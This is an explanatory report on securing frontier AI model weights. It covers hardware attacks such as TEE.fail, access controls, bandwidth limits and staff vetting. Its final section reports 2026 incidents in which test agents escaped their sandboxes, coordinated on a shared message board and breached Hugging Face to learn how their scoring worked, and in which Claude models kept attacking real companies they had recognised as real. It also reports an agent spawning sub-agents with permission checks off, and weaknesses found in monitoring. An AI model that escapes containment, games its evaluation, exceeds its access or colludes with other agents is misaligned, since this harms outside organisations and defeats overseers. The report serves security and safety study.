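In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an attack called TEE.fail, which shows the practical effect of excluding physical attacks. It requires physical access to a server. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack can extract secret keys from the protected environments of Intel's and AMD's latest processors. Some of these are attestation keys, which an attacker can also use to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, because it relies on the host processor to establish trust. The attacker could then run an AI workload without any protection. In Heron's case, the key server might release the weights to a machine that only appeared to be secure.

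The team's equipment cost less than $1,000. RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, the amateur, the same budget, although an amateur would lack both the researchers' skill and a way into the data centre. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software changes as a defence, but these would probably be expensive.

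Neither processor maker promised a fix. AMD said it had no plans to provide one because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier position unchanged. Their position is defensible if the customer runs the machines in a well-guarded building, but harder to defend if a cloud provider runs them. As SecurityWeek notes, these products are meant to keep data safe even from malicious insiders, and some insiders have physical access to the servers.

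Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (May 2026) describes attacks in the opposite direction, from the graphics card to the host. Two techniques, GDDRHammer and GeForge, exploit faults in the card's memory. In a demonstration on a consumer card, GeForge gave the attacker full control of the host. The researchers said that both techniques could do the same with a workstation card. The researchers did not attack confidential computing, and these cards are not the accelerators in frontier data centres. But the result is a reason to take the draft's rule about signed code seriously, because hostile code on a graphics processor can endanger the host.

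For now, chip protection and site protection cannot replace each other. Confidential computing can stop an intruder who has taken over the host's software, which guards and locked doors would not do. But the chip may not withstand physical tampering, so guards, mantraps and the two-person rule have to keep attackers away from it. A developer that rents machines in someone else's building depends on the data centre's operator for this physical security, just as it depends on a partner that holds a copy of the weights to protect them.

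### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a different kind of hardware, the secure weight module, to defend against the most capable attackers. This sealed device would store a model's weights and do all the computing that uses them. The rest of the data centre could send it questions and receive answers through a very limited interface, but the weights would never leave the device. The experts in their study ranked it eighth among priorities for AI security, four places below confidential computing.

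| | Confidential computing | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A protected mode of general-purpose processors and accelerators | A sealed device built only for protecting and running a model |
| What has to work | Dozens of hardware and software components | A small set of fixed functions in hardware |
| Physical attack | Outside the makers' threat models | Part of what the device must resist |
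| Main use | Mostly inference so far, with training to follow | Inference, and possibly a few other functions |
| Availability | On sale | A proposal, probably several years from production |

The module's main advantage is simplicity. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, whereas an error in any of these may expose the weights on an ordinary server. The module could also be easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that the design has certain properties. Gekker and colleagues think such a proof is probably impractical for general-purpose chips with billions of transistors.

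Inside, write-once memory would hold the weights, and a separate memory would hold the inputs, intermediate values and answers. Fixed pathways would connect the two so that the chip could use the weights without copying them into the second memory. The chip could run only the instructions needed for inference, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else.

A secure weight module would be similar to the hardware security modules that already protect encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple circuits, and a secure weight module would need the power of a full GPU. Cryptographers have also spent decades proving that the operations of hardware security modules don't reveal the keys. Nobody has done the equivalent work for AI inference, and a model's answers always reveal something about the model, so a customer could still attempt distillation.

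Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the information in the model's answers. The module could hide the model's reasoning, return only the most likely next words instead of a full list of probabilities, or add a little random noise. It could also check for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures would make the model less useful to honest customers, and none is a proven defence. Distillation therefore remains an open problem for the module, as it does for every other protection that lets people use a model.

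The module also poses practical problems. Engineers need a way to update the firmware without making a genuine device fail its attestation checks. Someone has to hold the keys, and leaving them with the manufacturer, as current systems do, may be unwise. The module must also be fast enough to be worth using, and Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. Even if engineers solve these problems, a device made for inference does not protect the weights during training, so a developer would still need the other site and chip protections for the months before the model is finished.

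### Suppliers

An accelerator can only protect a model if nobody has altered the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other security mechanisms. In their draft, they say developers should keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by importance, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Developers should also inspect important hardware before use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery, they should test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read the chip's memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

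These tests would catch a feature that doesn't work, but they are less likely to catch sabotage by a state, which could design its changes to pass inspection or alter only a few chips. Buying from several suppliers helps with encryption devices, because a developer can place two different products on the same line. It helps much less with accelerators, since few companies make ones suitable for frontier models. Where there are few suppliers, the draft calls for other precautions.

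Manufacturing everything at home would give the United States more control, but Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to do that, so the rest of the plan has to allow for parts from abroad. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for IFP, Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department track components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes on which someone could tamper with them. Nevo also proposes that the government stockpile critical parts and share with chip companies more of its anti-tamper technology, some of which it has withheld because it is sensitive.

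Data also needs inspection, because a site with an air gap still has to import training data, code and documents, any of which may contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave. The draft requires a physically separate staging area where software screens everything that arrives and people review what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An air gap prevents a remote attacker from operating inside the network directly, but a poisoned file that the developer brings in can still do harm.

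### Time and money

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It reasons that a developer may not need this much protection now but could need it quickly. Developers should therefore start the slow parts early and leave the quick or disruptive ones until they decide to activate SL5.

Chips are among the slowest parts to secure because security features take years to develop, and the maker must include them before it finalises a design for manufacture. A developer that wants more secure accelerators in 2028 has to negotiate while those chips are still being designed. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. Counting from March 2026, when the SL5 draft appeared, it would be ready between September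 2027 and March 2030, and the later date would be too late for the Task Force's target.

Developers also had much security work left to do. In May 2025, Thiergart's personal judgement was that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun parts of SL4. She said some laboratories were much further behind. She wanted the work done in one to two years and thought the field was already about three years late.

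Even if the preparations succeed, six months could be too long to wait. OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra had critical cyber capabilities to confirming it in 25 days. Astra did not require SL5, but a future model might, with as little warning. Its developer would then have to suspend work on the model for months or continue under weaker protection. To avoid that choice, the developer would need to activate SL5 before tests showed the model required it.

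The other obstacle is cost, which Nevo expects to reach tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres, a rough figure given without a breakdown. The essay recommends starting with small pilot sites that support inference but not pre-training, where engineers could test equipment and the government could run sensitive work. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if the model turned out to need SL5 protection after it was trained. The government would own the full-scale sites and companies would help operate them, much as the US national laboratories work now.

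Nevo argues that the public should pay for this because companies have too little reason to do so themselves. A company bears only part of the damage if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. The argument is reasonable, but public ownership would not be enough to protect the models. A government site protects only the models that developers move into it, and the air gap would give developers a commercial reason to keep their best-selling models elsewhere.

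### Training at several sites

A developer may want to train one model across several data centres, for example because no single site has enough electricity. The accelerators then have to exchange updates to the weights throughout training. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates is about two terabytes, as large as the model, so the sites need a very fast connection.

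The SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one facility and prohibits direct network links between enclaves. A link fast enough to carry the updates could also be used to steal the weights. The draft also limits how much data can leave an enclave in a given time, and transfers above that limit have to travel on encrypted disks under guard.

Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this might make training across several sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which the sites work separately and exchange updates on disks once a day. A training run that normally combined updates every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one. Developers would have to find training methods that work despite such long gaps.

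Better encryption might also let a training run span several facilities, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any long-distance link can withstand a highly capable state, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. They have asked for evidence and say it may change the single-facility requirement. A developer designing an SL5 site today has to plan for each training run to fit inside one facility.

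## Restricting access to weights and data

Guards and tamper-resistant chips keep strangers away from a model, but some people and software must have access to it. In the case of Heron, the imagined model from earlier, engineers run the training, researchers study the model, programs move its files and AI agents carry out experiments. Any of them could copy the weights or help a thief do so. Heron's developer therefore has to decide who gets which kind of access, and for how long.

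### Who can reach the weights

The usual starting point is to apply least privilege to people as well as programs, giving each only the access their work requires. Very few of Heron's staff need to handle the raw weight file. Someone who writes safety tests has to send Heron questions but never has to open the file. A researcher who studies the model's inner workings needs a program that reads the weights, but she may only need to take away its results. An engineer who moves Heron to new machines needs a program that copies the file between two approved locations.

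Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls access for the few employees who need model weights. They must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. An intruder who takes over one account can't reach the weights unless that account has an active permission or a second person approves a new one. Having fewer active permissions at any moment also leaves the security team with less to monitor.

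The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter and would require at least one of the two people to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft also suggests enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can unlock the weights alone.

Usually, though, programs rather than people read the weights. A training job may use them for months without anyone filing a request. An insider could bypass the two-person rule by adding a few lines to that job's code, so the developer also has to control which code runs. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its sensitive code and a cryptographic signature on every change, and it makes particular teams responsible for the most important files. It also allows only pre-approved programs to run on staff devices, which it says blocks less sophisticated malware.

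Inside an SL5 weight enclave, no code could run until the developer had tested and signed it. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban interactive coding there, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another. Many researchers normally work this way, so the ban would be a real burden.

The developer also needs logs of who asked for what and who approved it. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual patterns. An alert during a slow copy may let someone stop it, though logs can't recover a file that has already been stolen.

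### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic activated ASL-3 with more than 100 security controls, many of them already standard at other security-conscious companies. It highlights its limits on outgoing data as more specific to protecting weights. The company had expected to need 5–10% of its employees working on security, and in May 2025 the share was 5.2%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls for weights. Suppose Heron's developer has the same ten, and a thief sends one of its engineers a link to a fake login page. The engineer's security key works only with the real site, so the page captures nothing useful. The thief then tries malware, but the engineer's laptop runs only approved programs.

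An attacker might steal a token, a piece of data that proves an engineer has logged in. He can't use it from his own computer, because the systems accept only approved devices and reject sensitive requests from unapproved networks. A privileged cloud session also expires after an hour. If he takes control of the engineer's laptop, he still needs a second employee to approve access to the weights. The developer has divided its network into segments, so breaking into a less sensitive system doesn't give him direct access to the weight store. Storage rules stop him from saving the weights to a cloud location outside the developer's perimeter. A limit on outgoing data slows any attempt to copy the weights out, which gives the monitoring software time to detect it.

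These are good controls against a thief who starts from outside, but it is harder to judge how well each works in practice because Anthropic withholds some details for public safety. Its next risk report, in August, lists ten controls again. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The redactions are reasonable because such details could help a thief, but they prevent outsiders from judging how serious the caveats are. Anthropic also uses outside auditors and hired attackers, and it says that audits of its first ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improving it.

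### Vetting staff

A developer that relies on a small group of trusted people needs reasons to trust them. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job comes to the protected models and the systems that keep them safe.

| Level | Background checks | Obligations the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form, modelled on the one for US security clearances | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
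| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus verified interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | The form and the interviews | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving the company |

After hiring, the company would screen staff again every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. At the two lowest levels, monitoring would consist of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, the company would monitor staff intensively whenever they used the most restricted systems. The US government guidance behind the draft notes that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as long-running grievances and conflicts with colleagues. It recommends using personnel records to spot such trouble, but notes that this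 could raise serious privacy concerns.

Only SenL-5 staff could enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair engineers, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout. Keeping two authorised people inside around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees per zone, not counting holiday cover or time spent escorting visitors.

### Access for AI agents

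AI agents now do some of the work that staff need access for. A developer can't vet an agent by interviewing referees, as it can with staff, and the same agent may run in thousands of copies. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or hijacked model as an insider threat. They say defences against states would also work against much of this threat, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

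The main protection is to separate the agents' experiments from the weights. Suppose an agent called Heron designs a new training method and writes the code to test it. Heron runs in a weight enclave, where its new code can't run because nobody has tested or signed it. The code runs elsewhere on the secure network, in a confined environment with few privileges. Heron could also send out only a plan of the experiment and have a less capable model carry it out. Separating the two lets research move quickly without giving untested code direct access to the weights.

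An incident at Anthropic shows how an agent can end up with more access than anyone intended. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many other jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it was neither logging that employee's AI use nor monitoring those agents.

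Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Its monitoring is still partial. One system examines 25% of the consequential actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. It does not yet cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. Blocking an action in advance is therefore safer than relying on a monitor to catch it, at least for anything near the weights.

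### Weight enclaves and outbound limits

Any work that needs to read the weights, such as training, inference or fine-tuning, happens inside a weight enclave. Everything else stays outside and communicates with the enclave through a controlled connection. Heron's answers leave through that connection, so a thief inside the enclave might send the weights out the same way.

A limit on outbound data makes the weights slow to steal without slowing most work, because the weights are far larger than the answers that most work requires. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the enclave's software can't raise it.

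Suppose Heron has a trillion weights and the finished model stores each in one byte, making a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. If outgoing data is limited to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a thief needs 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to copy the file out. At 1 Mbit/s it takes 93 days. Compressing each weight to four bits first would halve these times, but would probably reduce the quality of the stolen model.

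The same limit also restricts legitimate use. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a public service that sends out a million tokens a second needs about 32 Mbit/s.

| Outbound limit | Time to remove 1 TB | Time after compression to four bits | Tokens per second for honest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days | 1.4 days | 1,000,000 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 4.6 days | 312,500 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 31,250 |
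| 0.13 Mbit/s | 2 years | 1 year | 4,000 |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection and nobody notices. But customers would complain if their answers stopped, so the thief would have to use only a small share of it. With a tenth of the 32 Mbit/s connection, sending the uncompressed file would take 29 days.

The limit suits internal use much better than mass public service. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second, a 1 Mbit/s connection can carry the output of 625 agents working at once. That could be enough for a research team, but it is about 3% of what the public service needs.

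The developer can also send less data out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results inside the enclave, or moving systems that need a lot of data into it. If nine in ten of Heron's tokens were reasoning that the user did not need, removing them would cut the public service's traffic to 3.2 Mbit/s. A thief who used that entire connection would need 29 days to steal the weights.

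Thiergart and colleagues describe the bandwidth limit as a hard cap that protects the weights even if nobody detects the theft. That holds only if stealing the model takes longer than the model stays worth stealing. At 1 Mbit/s, an undetected thief would have the whole model in about three months. Extending that to two years would require a limit of 0.13 Mbit/s, which few teams could work with. At more practical speeds, the limit mainly gives defenders more time to detect the theft, which is why the draft also calls for traffic monitoring, checks for data hidden inside ordinary answers, and regular tests in which staff try to get data out.

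The bandwidth limit must apply to the enclave's connections combined, because ten links at 1 Mbit/s would leak data as fast as one link at 10 Mbit/s. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The draft says that a developer needs other controls if a protected model is not much larger than the output its users require. This could happen with smaller models or models that produce video.

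Anthropic uses a less strict version of the same idea. In 2025 it called its outbound limits preliminary and said it hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed. The February 2026 report claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic reports that setting the limits also helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. A company that sells access to its models to the public can't simply adopt the limits in the lowest rows of the table, but it could reserve a tight limit for its most sensitive research models and serve customers from a less protected site.

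### Research methods

Limits on outbound bandwidth do almost nothing to protect a developer's research methods. A two-page description of a new training technique might contain 5,000 characters, which would pass through a 1 Mbit/s connection in 0.04 seconds. An employee could also remember the technique and leak it without using the network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such methods. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Many leaks don't require a dishonest employee, because someone may say too much in a conference talk or over dinner, or leave a screen where a visitor can read it.

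Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Heron's developer could let one team see how it selects training data and another see how it runs reinforcement learning. Storing each document in fewer places also helps. Protecting the methods requires protecting the weights too, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to train the model.

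The two lowest levels of protection for insights are ordinary good practice and add little work, but the burden grows quickly after that. Level 3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, a programme for detecting insider threats, and divided networks. At levels 4 and 5, a company might have to put researchers in isolated, shielded rooms and restrict their travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than equivalent protection for weights would, because researchers use the secrets in their daily work.

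Stopping researchers from talking to each other could defeat the purpose, because they may make fewer discoveries worth protecting. That is a strong argument against putting an entire laboratory under level 5. It is weaker for a few methods that would save a rival years, which a developer can protect more strictly than the rest. These methods are hard to identify early enough, since a technique may circulate around the office for months before anyone realises how valuable it is.

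### Training data and test answers

Training data needs protection against both reading and alteration. A thief who reads it learns how the developer builds its models, while someone who alters it might plant a hidden weakness in Heron. Reading and altering are separate permissions, and many people who need to read a dataset have no reason to change it. A forum user called luiscosio, who says he helped with the SenL framework, informally describes it as covering training data, test sets, settings and staff. By his account, each item gets a label that determines who can use it, where, and with what logging. This labelling follows the same logic as the rules for weights.

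Answers to safety tests are small files that are easy to overlook. If they get into Heron's training data, Heron may score well from memory, and the developer learns less about what it can do. The same problem arises if an agent can read the answers during a test. Developers use these tests to decide how much protection a model needs, so a leaked answer file can lead to the wrong security level. Neither the model nor the people and programs that train it should have access to the answers.

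Some data is dangerous whoever trains on it. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would apply only to a narrow set, such as new data that links changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Critics can point out that much relevant data is already public and that restrictions slow down legitimate research on diseases. The proposal largely allows for the first objection by concentrating on new data. How much it would slow research depends on how narrow the restricted set stays and how quickly qualified researchers can get approval.

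A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text.

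This matters for containment because the protection goes with the weights. A thief who steals a filtered model also gets the gap in its knowledge, but not the developer's filters on customer requests. But the gap can be filled. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, which may infer more from general science. A state could also do much more retraining than the experiment tried.

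The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the published model on viral sequences. Filtering makes misuse harder, especially for people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, but a well-equipped laboratory can partly reverse its effect.

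### Insiders and private vetting

ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This includes ordinary engineers whose jobs give them such access. The two-person rule makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls as a whole would stop them, or would stop states that use new chains of attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer can currently defend against such attackers.

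A dishonest insider might get past the two-person rule by finding a careless or dishonest colleague. Suppose one in 100 approvers works for the same thief as the insider. An insider who can choose the approver will ask that person. If software picks the approver at random, each request has only a 1% chance of reaching the accomplice, and an honest approver may become suspicious. The government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on recommends rotating approval duty for this reason. Rotation doesn't help if approvers are busy and accept any plausible justification.

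Better vetting would reduce the number of dishonest insiders, but companies can use only information that private employers may lawfully obtain, and a person recruited by a foreign intelligence service may have no criminal record or suspicious debts. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. A company might need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers to do better. Nevo gives some support for government involvement by including personnel security in the national programme proposed for reaching SL5. However, government involvement could exclude foreign researchers on whom a laboratory depends, or make hiring much slower.

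Developers often have less control over contractors than over employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people.

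The contractors could use the models but could not reach the weights. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search the surviving transcripts. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. This is fairly reassuring about the outcome but less so about the controls, because the filters were off for eleven months before anyone noticed.

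### Stolen credentials

A thief with valid credentials looks like an authorised user. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released generally, but not to weights or customer data. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day.

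The incident supports keeping permission to use a model separate from permission to read its weights, because losing the key did not expose the weights. The response was quick, but only after the access had gone unnoticed for about two weeks. The contractors also connected through the vendor's environment, so a rule that rejects unfamiliar networks might not have stopped them. Keys that expire within hours, like the privileged sessions Anthropic uses internally, would have shortened the exposure if the contractors could not renew them. At 10 Mbit/s, two weeks would be long enough to copy out all of Heron's weights.

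Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and because AI improves attackers' tools faster than defenders can adapt. The company also argues that restricting legitimate access to a model, for example with stricter customer checks, makes stealing the weights more attractive. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. If it is true, a developer that tightens the rules for customers should strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time.

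### The pull of research speed

Access controls also weaken because they slow people down. Suppose a researcher normally tries 20 small changes to a program in a day. If testing and signing each version takes an hour, she can try at most eight in an eight-hour day. She will ask for an exception, and her manager may have good reasons to grant it. In May 2025, Anthropic's list of remaining work included reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. The old instructions that let its agents skip permission checks were a leftover exception of this kind.

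Developers can avoid some of the delay while keeping the controls by letting staff experiment freely on less dangerous models outside the enclaves, and by making exceptions expire unless someone renews them. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves time, but it makes an AI model part of the system that guards the weights. A human should still approve any change that affects who can access the weights.

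According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic had begun two "moonshot" research projects by 2 April 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the projects aim for unprecedented security, but that the company describes its roadmap goals as "no hard commitments". Anthropic can therefore postpone these goals if they interfere with research.

Competition tempts developers to postpone security measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. Each week of delay would then mean more lost research than it does today, and developers would find it harder to refuse requests to skip the two-person rule.

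## How test environments failed in 2026

Testers switch off some of a model's protections to find out what it can do without them. During these tests, the environment may be the only thing that keeps the model away from other people's computers. In 2026, environments at several leading developers failed to contain the models, which broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

Most of the failures happened in capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of data, called a flag, on a machine inside the environment, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Because the model has been told to attack something, it may attack the wrong target if it can reach the outside world.

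### The Hugging Face breach

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software weaknesses into working attacks, using tens of thousands of agents that ran on several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the later damage to one of those models, an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those had no solution.

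OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions, filters and automatic review that restrain the models its customers use. It monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many of its training runs, but not during these tests.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. However, the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which had a limited internet connection. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used the service as a message board.

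The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Others refused, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

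Many of the agents had already worked out their flags by a shortcut. They expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended method, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

The first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the research model.

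| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent in training reaches the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the shared service fails |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt service |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
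| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's alert. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI could have acted much sooner. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of this. They fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

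The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later acknowledged limited use of four accounts on other outside services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, although the company says they did not affect customers' data.

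OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed training runs and began rebuilding its test environment. It now requires monitoring the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

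OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. An incident of a kind the monitors had not seen would be a better test. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same exercise when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Testers cannot just leave those protections on, because the test is meant to show what the model can do without them.

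Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models for their experiments. They spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, many with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say the only redactions important to their conclusions are noted in the text. They did not examine the incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's response. The main evidence on those is OpenAI's own account.

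### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. On 23 July, the day the review began, it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. It made the incidents public in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

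All three were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, the security-testing company that worked with RAND on the security levels. The models kept their safety training but ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for the public. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. No model had to defeat a barrier to get out of the test environment.

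Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, also in an environment from Irregular. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) describes the harm in that case, which comes first in the table.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it reacted during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information | Tried to abandon the task, could not, and then broke in |
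| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

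When Anthropic published its first disclosure, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the three cases either, although the earliest dated from April. The fourth case happened even earlier, in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The AI agents Anthropic used for its first search had missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

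Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. This is better evidence than the first search provided, but the scan could have missed relevant transcripts, and Claude could have misjudged those it reviewed.

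Anthropic also changed its explanation after the longer investigation. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from various points in the transcript. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

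The internal research model had originally stopped on its own, but in the same kind of experiment it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because before doing harm the models wrote, this time correctly, that the exercise was simulated.

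A sealed environment would have kept the models from harming anyone outside it, and Anthropic still says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the open connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept acting against a company it had recognised as real. If a developer only closes the connection, the model may behave the same way the next time something is left open.

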